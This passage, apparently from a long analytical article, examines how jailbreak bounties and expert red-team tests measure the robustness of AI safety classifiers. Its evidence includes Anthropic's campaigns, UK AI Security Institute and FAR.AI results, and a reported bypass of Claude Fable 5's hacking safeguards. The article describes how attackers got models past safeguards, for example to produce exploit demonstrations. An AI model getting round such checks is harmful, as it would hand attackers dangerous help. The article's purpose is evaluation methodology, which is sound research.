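| Top prize | At least $25,000 | At least $25,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Refusals of production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

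The two-classifier system refused the most ordinary traffic and also had the highest vulnerability rate, so a looser setting cannot explain its poor result. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. Their comparison table ranks the systems by vulnerability rate without uncertainty intervals, but readers can calculate these from the published counts.

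### How much of the ranking could be luck?

The table gives exact Poisson intervals, which assume that breaks occur independently at a constant rate. Each interval runs from the lowest to the highest true average that could reasonably have produced the observed count. For one observed break, that range is 0.025 to 5.6 breaks. Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives the production system's interval, 0.0001 to 0.028 breaks per thousand queries.

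All four intervals overlap. The production system's interval contains the two-classifier system's measured rate of 0.0187, so the production system could be as weak as the old design and have done better in its campaign by chance.

A conditional test compares two rates directly, whereas checking whether their intervals overlap is crude. The two-classifier system and the production system together had 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries, and the production system received 22.2% of those queries. If the two were equally robust, each vulnerability would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up in the production campaign, so we would expect about three of the 14 there, but only one was found. Under that assumption, the probability of finding one or none would be 0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³, or about 0.15.

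The old system's measured rate is 3.7 times the new one's. A difference this large would appear about one time in seven between two equally robust systems, and most researchers require one in 20 or less before they call a difference significant. The data are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to more than 150.

The claim about universal jailbreaks is weaker still. Attackers found four against the two-classifier system and none against the production system, but the two-classifier campaign was larger. If the two systems were equally robust, there would still be a 37% chance that all four came from the larger campaign.

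A longer campaign would probably have settled the matter. If Anthropic had collected 695,000 queries on the production system and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, it would have found three or four, compared with 13 for the old design. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the probability of a gap at least that large in the production system's favor would be between 0.01 and 0.025.

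Grouping the systems by design gives stronger evidence. The exchange classifier, the cascade and the production system all read the answer together with the question, and together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. The older design had 13 in 695,000, and the same test gives a probability of about 0.045 for this comparison. That supports the claim that exchange classifiers are harder to break, but only modestly, because this is one of several groupings that could be chosen after seeing the results. There is no evidence for ranking the three systems within the group. Comparing the production system with the other two gives a probability of about 0.5, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

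The data give fair support to the claim that the new design is more robust than the old one, but none to the ranking of its three versions. The production system can still be a reasonable choice, since it also costs far less to run. The claim that these savings came without a measured loss of robustness is weaker than "highest robustness" but better supported.

### What changed between the campaigns

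Anthropic changed several things between campaigns besides the system under attack. It made most of these changes before it tested the cascade, and kept them for the production system. The calculations so far assume that only the system under attack differed.

Some of the changes probably made the later systems look weaker than they were. Participants in the later campaigns received practice questions with grading rubrics, which Cunningham and colleagues found improved submissions. The top prize also rose. Anthropic replaced API credits, which people could spend on anything, with access to a special version of the model. Any unrelated use of the credits in the first two campaigns would have added queries without adding attacks, lowering the measured rate for the older systems.

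Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, to push people towards universal ones. An attack that answers six of eight questions still counts as a high-risk vulnerability, but participants had less reason to report it, which could make the later systems look stronger. The new payments also added 5% for each answer with at least three-quarters as much detail as an unguarded model's, so people may have spent longer improving attacks that already worked.

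Replacing four of the eight questions could make the bounty easier or harder, because questions in the prototype bounty varied widely in difficulty. When an attack needs six answers out of eight, replacing two hard questions with two easy ones could turn several failed attacks into high-risk vulnerabilities.

Even the count of queries depends partly on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were not really red teaming. The rule is sensible, but it would also exclude queries from a careful attacker who seldom triggers a refusal, and it would do so more often if the classifier refused less. They do not explain in the paper how they treated a vulnerability found by such a user.

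Nobody can work out the net effect of these changes from the published figures. Redwood's experiment avoided the problem because the same contractors attacked every version during the same two weeks, in random order, without knowing which one they faced. In each new campaign, Anthropic could do something similar by secretly assigning some participants to the previous system. This would use some paid red-teaming time on a system Anthropic planned to retire, but it would separate improvements in the classifier from changes in the questions, the prizes and the participants.

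### Why discovery times mislead

The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in the production system reported 30 hours of work. All participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the same system. Either figure can be used as the time needed to find one vulnerability, though the second is about 58 times the first.

The 30-hour figure excludes everyone who failed. If ten people each plan to spend 50 hours on a classifier, and one breaks it after 20 hours while the other nine give up after 50, the average discovery time is 20 hours. But the group has spent 470 hours for one break, and a newcomer who planned on 20 hours would probably fail. Statisticians call the nine unfinished searches censored, because they ended before a break occurred. Mean time per break handles censoring correctly when the rate of breaks is constant, because the total includes the hours of those who failed.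 Redwood calculated its 13 and 26 minutes this way.

The shortest discovery time in a campaign is also a flawed measure because it tends to fall as more discoveries come in. Cunningham and colleagues cite the production system's minimum of 30 hours, the highest of any system, as evidence of robustness. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the expected minimum would be 30 hours with one discovery but about 2.3 hours with 13.

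A system with one known vulnerability has an advantage on this measure. That advantage would grow if Anthropic ended the campaign earlier, since fewer people would have had time to find a vulnerability. A measure of robustness that improves when people test less should not be used to rank systems.

A single discovery time can be a misleading measure of how hard a classifier is to break. The exchange classifier's one universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find, the longest time in the paper, but its only other high-risk vulnerability must have taken less than 30 hours, because the production system had the highest minimum discovery time. The 100-hour figure alone would make the exchange classifier look like the hardest system to break.

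Participants reported these times themselves. In the later campaigns, Anthropic required them to document how they had developed each attack and to estimate the time, which should make the reports more careful. Participants may still exaggerate to make a report look more impressive, or leave out the reading and failed experiments that led to the idea. Redwood avoided this by timing people with a clock, but it could only time work done on its own web page.

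### Hours and queries are not standard units

Different campaigns counted hours differently. Anthropic counted time on the production system in five-minute blocks, whereas for the prototype it had set the block length using a survey of participants. With five-minute blocks, a person who sends a message, thinks for 20 minutes and sends another gets credit for ten minutes of work. The 1,736 hours may therefore understate the effort compared with the prototype's 4,720, and the loose bound on universal jailbreaks may be somewhat tighter than it looks.

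Counting queries avoids guessing what people did between messages, but it treats every message as the same amount of work. Participants sent about 114 queries for each estimated hour on the production system, or almost two a minute. That is too fast for writing careful attacks, so many of the queries probably came from scripts, repeated tries or small variations on one prompt. A participant who automates can add tens of thousands of queries in a weekend. If the script finds nothing, the measured success rate per query falls and the classifier looks more robust, even if the script never had a realistic chance of succeeding.

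The Poisson calculation also requires queries to be independent, and they are not. An attacker who finds a promising approach will try many variations on it, so one good idea can lead to several successful reports. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many people found the 13 vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system. If five people found them and we count each person once, the comparison with the production system becomes five against one, and the probability that equal systems would produce such a difference rises from 0.15 to 0.60. Such clustering always makes the intervals in the table too narrow.

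### Unequal skill

An average over many attackers doesn't show how much they differ. Redwood's researchers found worse failures than the contractors did with the same tool, partly because they searched differently. A few skilled people also dominated Gray Swan's second contest.

This affects what we can conclude from the 3,000 hours. Suppose one attacker in 200 could break the prototype within a week and the others never could. The chance that none of the invited bounty's 183 active participants could break it is 0.995¹⁸³, or about 40%. If none could, the bounty would have ended without a universal jailbreak even after 30,000 hours, and only new participants could have changed the result.

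We can also calculate an upper bound on the share of people who could break the prototype. If none of 183 participants could break it in the time they spent, then at the 95% confidence level at most about 1.6% of similar people could have done so. This bound is less impressive than one break per 1,000 hours, but it is more useful for a system that thousands of people might attack. It applies only to people like those Anthropic invited. Experts working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks in the cascade, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

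### What software bug bounties show about new people

Companies have paid outsiders to find software bugs for much longer than they have paid for jailbreaks, and their records show how discoveries become less frequent over time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards that 35 public programmes paid through HackerOne. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries in the first weeks. After that, the number of discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch.

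The total number of bugs a programme finds grows in proportion to t^0.6, where t is how long it has run. It therefore finds about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and running it for twice as long finds only about 50% more bugs. Recruiting more people did much better. Across programmes, the number of bugs rose in proportion to h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers who had enrolled, so twice as many researchers went with slightly more than twice as many bugs.

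Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the limits of each researcher, who finds the bugs that their particular skills and habits help them find and then runs out. A few researchers found many bugs and most found few, but even the best found a limited number in any one programme.

Financial incentives reinforced the effect by encouraging researchers to move on to other programmes. The chance that a researcher went on to find a k-th bug in the same programme fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while the total reward grew only as k^1.40, so the expected payoff fell as k^−0.45. Each new programme that opened on HackerOne in a given month was associated with one or two fewer reports to each existing programme. The paper advises companies to focus on recruiting new participants rather than keeping those who have already done well.

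Large, well-known companies may attract more researchers because they have more bugs to find, in which case recruiting more people would produce fewer extra bugs than one would predict from the 1.10. Maillart and colleagues also had no data on the hours that researchers worked, so they could not tell how much of the fall in the discovery rate came from bugs becoming harder to find and how much from people losing interest.

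Jailbreaks may not become harder to find in the way software bugs do. A software company normally fixes a bug once somebody reports it, so the easy bugs disappear. Anthropic left the demo's classifiers unchanged throughout its public challenge, so a weakness that one entrant found was still there for the next. The passes in that challenge came at the end, and in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, successes rose in step with attempts throughout. Discoveries in a classifier bounty may well speed up while people learn the defence and slow down only later, when each of them has run out of ideas.

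Either pattern undermines the assumption of a constant rate behind the bound of one break per 1,000 hours. The bound describes an average hour in a two-month programme with 183 active people. If those people had already tried their best ideas, another 3,000 hours from them would have added less assurance than the first 3,000, and less than 3,000 hours from newcomers. A report of effort-to-break therefore needs to give the number of people as well as the hours. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of queries for all four campaigns and the hours for one, but not the number of participants in any of them, so a reader cannot tell whether 695,000 queries came from 20 people or 500.

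## Do expert teams break what bounty participants could not?

At least once, expert red teamers have broken a system that bounty participants could not. Participants sent 569,000 queries to the cascade, Anthropic's two-stage classifier system, but none found an attack that got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, and that this took "substantial effort and automated tools".

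The paper does not name the experts or report how many jailbreaks they found or how many hours they spent. They may have come from one of the three outside organisations that tested versions of the system: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group.

It is also unclear how much further the experts got than the bounty participants. Early in the paper, the team defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions. Participants had already found five attacks on the cascade that got answers to at least six of the eight questions at half detail, and all five would meet that definition. The footnote makes sense as a correction only if the experts did something the participants had not. Presumably they got answers to all eight questions in nearly full detail, but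 the paper doesn't confirm this.

The footnote also affects how to read the result for the later production system. Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for that system rests on the bounty alone, and the bounty had made the earlier cascade look stronger than it was.

### Expert break times, from ten minutes to seven hours

The best public figures on how long experts need come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the Institute reported that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, though only for certain kinds of malicious request. In a talk, the Institute's Xander Davies illustrated a gap of this size with times of ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the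 later one (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*).

Each time may come from a single attempt by one team, so luck could account for part of the gap. If the two models were equally hard to break and teams found jailbreaks at a constant rate, the chance that the later model would take at least r times as long as the earlier one would be 1/(1 + r), or about 2% for r = 42. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. But the Institute could choose which two models to compare, and a pair chosen for its contrast would exaggerate the general trend.

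The discovery times from Anthropic's bounties leave out everyone who gave up. Davies reported that his team had broken every system it tested, so the Institute's times leave out no failed searches. The Institute's seven hours are therefore closer to what a skilled team should expect to spend than the 30 hours reported for Anthropic's production system.

The time experts need to break a model also varies with the subject and the developer. Davies reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. His team needed about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements to companies' dedicated work on a subset of misuse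 requests, so a model can look very robust in its developer's documentation while people online easily get it to produce other harmful text.

In spring 2026 the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it had deployed prevented the Institute from verifying how well the final safeguards worked. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness, but no outside test had confirmed it.

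### Thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5

A few weeks later, Anthropic reported a very different result for its own hacking safeguards. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to stop people from using the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which here meant one that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

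The six hours for GPT-5.5 is how long one team took to succeed, while Anthropic's thousands of hours combine the work of many groups and include all the failed attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic did not break down its total, so its own staff could have contributed most of it and the Institute very little.

Fable 5 also had much stricter classifiers than earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's first prototype had been hard to break partly for the same reason. Better classifiers could also explain some of the result, since Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

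Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards before and after an update in June and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the developer's summary of a government test, and it omits the hours spent testing, the number of attempts and the results by type of request.

### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

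A safeguard bypass appears to have prompted the order. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic later wrote that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review the report. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said the researchers had tried the technique only on publicly known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws. Anthropic's own tests fit her assessment, since all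 eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had evidently not closed an easy bypass despite thousands of hours of red teaming, probably because the testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. They may have seen similar narrow bypasses and thought them too minor to pursue. Willison had criticised Anthropic's first bounty for the same narrow focus on universal jailbreaks.

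Anthropic calls the bypass a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work. That is fair for finding known flaws, but less so for the exploit demonstration, because Anthropic's later post on Fable's safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects the classifiers to block. So the classifiers seem to have failed to block something they should have, even if the result gave attackers nothing new.

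Anthropic responded by training a new classifier against the technique, but it blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also opened a HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Who decides what counts as a break?

Anthropic had already rejected another claim, from a hacker known as Pliny, who said shortly after the launch that he had jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs he shared and that others contained general information from public sources. It argued that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity.

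That definition is reasonable and resembles the one Anthropic used for its bounties, but the claim remains unverified. Outputs that an outsider posts online are much weaker proof than a bounty report, which lets the organiser look up the original messages, and the company judging those outputs has an obvious interest in the verdict.

Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is drafting a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks to make such arguments easier to settle. The scale scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The sum of these scores sets a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic can raise this level at its discretion but cannot lower it.

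If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, scoring stops and it gets level 0. The Amazon bypass would probably get this score if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, even though the technique was easy to use. An experienced attacker would gain little from it. But under this rule, the same weakness in a company's classifier gets a lower severity score when other companies' models will do the same thing without a jailbreak. A developer's severity scores could therefore fall without any change to its classifiers.

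### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four companies' models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. With eight questions, the attack would have to work on at least seven, one more than Anthropic requires for a high-risk vulnerability.

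The team broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, and its software recombined them into new attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying technical report, covers 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts guided. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weakest models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It estimated that an attacker with its tools could find one on either model for under $300. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

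The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, with the same limits as the bound of one break per 1,000 hours from Anthropic's bounty. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about three in 1,000 of all combinations could still work, at the 95% confidence level. A toolkit that can generate 10,000 combinations might therefore contain as many as 30 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and its prices exclude the cost of building its tools. A real attacker would have to build something similar first, though many of the parts are public.

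The study is the best available evidence on what expertise adds, because its random and expert-guided attacks used the same building blocks and targeted the same models. For some models, expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. If the counts come from the 1,000 random attacks and the 500 expert-guided ones, the success rate per attack rose about twentyfold. But the expert-guided attacks found none on the two strongest models, at least in 500 attempts. FAR.AI expects that an expert who can learn from each result and improve the attack would do better still.

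The table sets these results beside the other expert tests. It includes only searches for universal jailbreaks, so it leaves out Amazon's.

| Who tested | Target | Effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts outside Anthropic's bounty | The cascade, guarding Claude Opus 4 | "Substantial", with automated tools | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two unnamed models released six months apart | Ten minutes for the first, seven hours for the second | Yes, for both |
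| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards | Six hours | Yes |
| US government, UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic | Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards | Thousands of hours in total | None by 30 June 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 for each model | Yes, hundreds |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,500 attack combinations | None |

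Fable 5 is the only system in the table that both government testers and FAR.AI failed to break, and Anthropic set it to refuse many harmless requests. An outsider can't tell from these tests how much of its resistance would remain at a looser setting.

### What bounty participants may disclose

Anthropic published detailed figures for its first bounty and named the winners of the public challenge. The public knows much less about recent bounties.

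In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another invited bounty on an updated version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on CBRN subjects and invited both 2024 participants and new ones. The bounty ended that month, and participants moved to a new one on Claude Opus 4. The models and prizes match those of the first two campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues describe, so the results probably appeared in their January 2026 paper, about eight months later.

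Anthropic now runs the bounty continuously. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which Anthropic shares only with participants. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its live classifiers. The 2024 bounty used a prototype that was too strict to sell, so the current program is a better test of a released product.

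Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but without permission they may not reveal the questions, other participants' identities, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak they found, even one Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic alone decides whether an answer is harmful enough to earn money. The terms do not require Anthropic to publish results.

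OpenAI has run biology bounties for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 for an attack that answered five questions. It was also covered by a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI decides whether outsiders learn that someone succeeded.

Such a prize is much harder to win when an attack must answer more questions. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of answering any one question, independently of the others. It would answer all five of OpenAI's questions about 33% of the time, all eight in Anthropic's later campaigns 17% of the time, and all ten in the 2024 bounty 11% of the time. In practice, an attack that answers one question is more likely to answer the next, so the differences would be smaller, but it would still be misleading to compare two companies by whether anyone had claimed the prize.

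OpenAI's safeguards also differ from Anthropic's in design, though both use a filter that needs little compute to decide what a more compute-intensive one should check. Cunningham and colleagues explain that OpenAI's first filter looks for dangerous subjects such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. An attacker would therefore have to hide the subject from OpenAI's first filter or get past the second. Side-by-side results from the two companies' bounties could have shown which design resists attacks better.

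Companies have good reason to keep the attacks themselves secret, since publishing a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons would be dangerous. They have much less reason to withhold the number of participants, queries and successful attacks. Anthropic's 2026 paper included most of these figures without giving attackers anything they could use. When a company decides case by case whether to publish, it has an incentive to announce the bounties that nobody won. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the footnote about the cascade, because readers could not have learned its contents from the bounty results.

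### What skill, tools, access and numbers each add

Skill seems to matter a great deal, but mostly in combination with tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack it introduced as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues later found it to be the most effective attack against Anthropic's deployed classifier. The experts who broke the cascade may have used something similar, but Cunningham and colleagues do not name their tools.

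A tool like this changes what effort-to-break means, because experts may spend months developing it but each later attack could take hours. The person running it also needs less skill than its developers. A low success rate among bounty participants who start with a chat window and a few ideas is therefore poor evidence of what a team with such software could do.

The effect of access is harder to assess, because developers decide how much each group of testers gets. Knowing how one defence worked helped Nasr and colleagues' automated attack on it, and practice questions helped Anthropic's bounty participants. Neither gain required more testers or more skilled ones. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to give US government evaluators expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside them. Any advantage those evaluators have over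 bounty participants will come partly from this access and support.

Having many testers mainly adds variety. Records from software bounties suggest that new people find bugs earlier testers missed. An expert team is small by definition, and its members tend to look for what they were asked to find. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of Fable 5's release, using a technique Moussouris considered easy.

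A larger bounty might have found that bypass sooner, but only if it had paid for narrow attacks. Anthropic has instead moved its main bounty towards rewarding universal jailbreaks. The separate programme it opened for Fable 5 after the suspension accepts any potential hacking jailbreak for review.

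## Does a human attack remain a held-out test once the defender learns from it?

A human attack stops being a held-out test once the defender trains on it, because blocking it afterwards shows only that the training worked. A new attack by the same person is harder to interpret, because an attacker is fully independent of a classifier only if nothing they did earlier influenced its training data, threshold or design. Developers who run bounties have good reason to give up this independence, since every successful attack reveals a weakness they can fix.

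### Why people began as an independent test

The participants in Anthropic's first bounty were nearly independent of the prototype, because software had written most of the attacks in the prototype's training data and the participants' habits had little influence on it. Unlike a recorded list of attacks, the participants also adapted to what the classifiers blocked. They could find weaknesses that Anthropic had not thought to look for, such as the fault that let text through after a block.

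Even so, Anthropic and the participants had some sources in common. Anthropic's software imitated published jailbreaks, which participants could also read. Some participants used language models to develop their attacks, and Anthropic had used language models to write its training data. If those models were similar, their attacks may have shared phrasing and structure without either side copying the other.

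### How defenders learn from their attackers

When Cunningham and colleagues tested their later classifiers on recorded attacks, they used only exchanges from red teamers whose data had never been used to train the classifiers. This suggests that other red teamers' exchanges had been used in training, though the paper does not report how many. The team also used human attacks for tuning, setting the threshold of the cascade's first stage so that it flagged the vast majority of examples in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data.

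The same attackers can also return for later tests. Anthropic invited its 2024 participants back for another bounty in May 2025 and moved them on to the next one when it ended. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many attackers in any of their four campaigns had taken part before.

Anthropic also reused questions across campaigns. Before the third, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the four it had removed, with their rubrics, for practice. The four it kept had already been used in two campaigns, and Anthropic had the results. If the set did not change again, none of the eight questions was new when people attacked the production system.

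Gray Swan reuses human attacks more openly. According to the regional Forbes article *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, about 15,000 people use Arena, the company's contest platform. Gray Swan uses the data they produce to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. It advertises Cygnal as trained on attacks that reliably work against the latest models.

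If a customer used Shade to test a system guarded by Cygnal, a low success rate would be weak evidence about attackers who had never entered Arena, because both products draw on the same contests. The overlap matters less for a developer who has bought only Shade. Gray Swan says most of the attacks its contestants discover have not been published, so they may still be new to that developer's model.

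The contests also draw on the same people repeatedly. Forbes describes a security engineer named Bettridge who entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year. The training data probably contains many examples of how he attacks a model. Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as customers, so one pool of attackers supplies evidence about much of the industry.

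### What goes wrong when a test set is reused

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem. A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy the first time it is used. If the researcher then adjusts the model based on the result and tests it on the same set again, the new estimate tends to be too high, because the adjustments partly fit chance features of that set.

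Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this on pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 rows of data, each with 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels chosen at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They trained on half the rows and held out the rest. Then they kept only the columns that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves, and predicted each label by a vote of the 500 strongest. This classifier appeared to be right over 63% of the time on the held-out rows.

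The extra 13 points come from adding up many small chance agreements. On the held-out rows, a column that passes the check agrees with the label by about 0.0152 on average, in units where the random variation of a single number is 1. Over 500 columns, this chance agreement adds up to about 7.6, while the random variation grows only to √500, or about 22.4. Because the total agreement is about a third as large as the random variation, the sum gives the right answer about 63% of the time. The chance agreement disappears on new rows, and the extra 13 points disappear with it.

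The paper also limits the harm from reusing a held-out set. If everything the researcher has learned from the set fits into k bits, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^k. For a test that would mislead 1% of the time on fresh data, the limit is 8% after three yes-or-no answers. After seven, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A company that runs a bounty gets the full text of the attacks, which is far more than seven bits, so the limit gives no guarantee for a recorded collection that its researchers have studied.

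Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, which lets researchers use the held-out set only through a program. If a model does about as well on the held-out set as in training, the program reports only that. If the results differ, it reports the held-out result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a fixed number of these differences. In the experiment on random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

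An outside body could guard a collection of human jailbreaks in this way. But the theory assumes that test cases are drawn independently from one unchanging population, and attackers change what they send when a defence changes. Before Thresholdout, the only known safe approach was to collect a new held-out set after each round of adjustments. For a classifier, the closest equivalent is a new campaign of human attacks.

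### How a defence can improve only against people it knows

A new campaign is a held-out test only to the extent that its participants are new. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed in a first campaign, whoever sends them, and the developer trains the classifier on the successful ones. The original attackers tend to repeat their techniques, so their success rate falls to 1%, but the new classifier is no better against anyone else. A second campaign would then find a success rate of 1% if only the original attackers took part and 10% if only new ones did.

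| Share of attacks sent by returning participants | Success rate in the second campaign | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | None |
| Half | 5.5% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 2.8% | 3.6 times |
| All | 1% | 10 times |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer with the third row's results could truthfully report that attacks now succeed less than a third as often, even though a malicious newcomer could break the system as easily as before. Ziegler suspected that Redwood's injury filter had similarly learned the style of the project's own attackers.

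Real campaigns could also be biased in the other direction. Returning participants have had more practice and know where the old system was weak, so they may succeed more often than newcomers. Separate success rates for the two groups would show which effect was larger, but Anthropic's published rates combine them.

### What a tester can hold out

A test can be new to a classifier in several ways, and success in one of them does not imply success in the others.

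| What the tester holds out | What a good result shows | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The classifier does not rely on particular attackers' habits | The technique, if other people used it too |
| An attack technique | The classifier recognises a kind of attack that was absent from training | The questions, and parts of the technique that resemble known ones |
| A question set | The classifier has not memorised the questions | The way the attacker disguises them |
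| A time period | The classifier keeps working as attackers' behaviour changes | Old attacks that people still use |

The roughly 7,000 exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues collected test the classifiers on held-out attackers. This is better than holding out some of each person's attacks, since one attacker's messages often resemble each other. But people in the same bounty can learn the same published tricks and practise on the same past questions, so the collection may contain few techniques that the classifiers had not trained on.

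The team also reused this test set. When it combined two classifiers, it chose the weighting that let the fewest attacks through on those same exchanges. Dwork and colleagues warn about this practice, though the harm here was probably small. One adjustable weight cannot overfit much to thousands of exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well for the best combination. A live campaign then tested the production system's weights on attacks that had not been used to choose them.

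A test that holds out the questions but not the attacker gives a narrower result, as OpenAI's work on prompt injection illustrates. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, broke 84% of the scenarios in a replica of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had run, against 13% for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, so it is a strong attacker.

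OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in scenarios held out from training. The scenarios were new, but GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence that it resists attackers that use different methods.

### Do defences trained on known attacks stop new kinds?

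Studies mostly agree that training on a jailbreak helps against similar attacks and much less against attacks that work differently. The best evidence that it helps against similar attacks comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Anthropic, New York University and MATS, a research training programme. The paper argues that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and train against them quickly, because defences meant to last often fail within hours of release.

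The researchers chose six published attack strategies, including ciphers, long lists of sample dialogues, and programs that use one language model to attack another. The defender saw a few successful examples of each, sometimes only one. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the team trained an input classifier on these and on harmless requests. The harmful requests in the test differed from those in training, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising them. The team also set the classifier's threshold so that the refusal rate would stay about the same as before.

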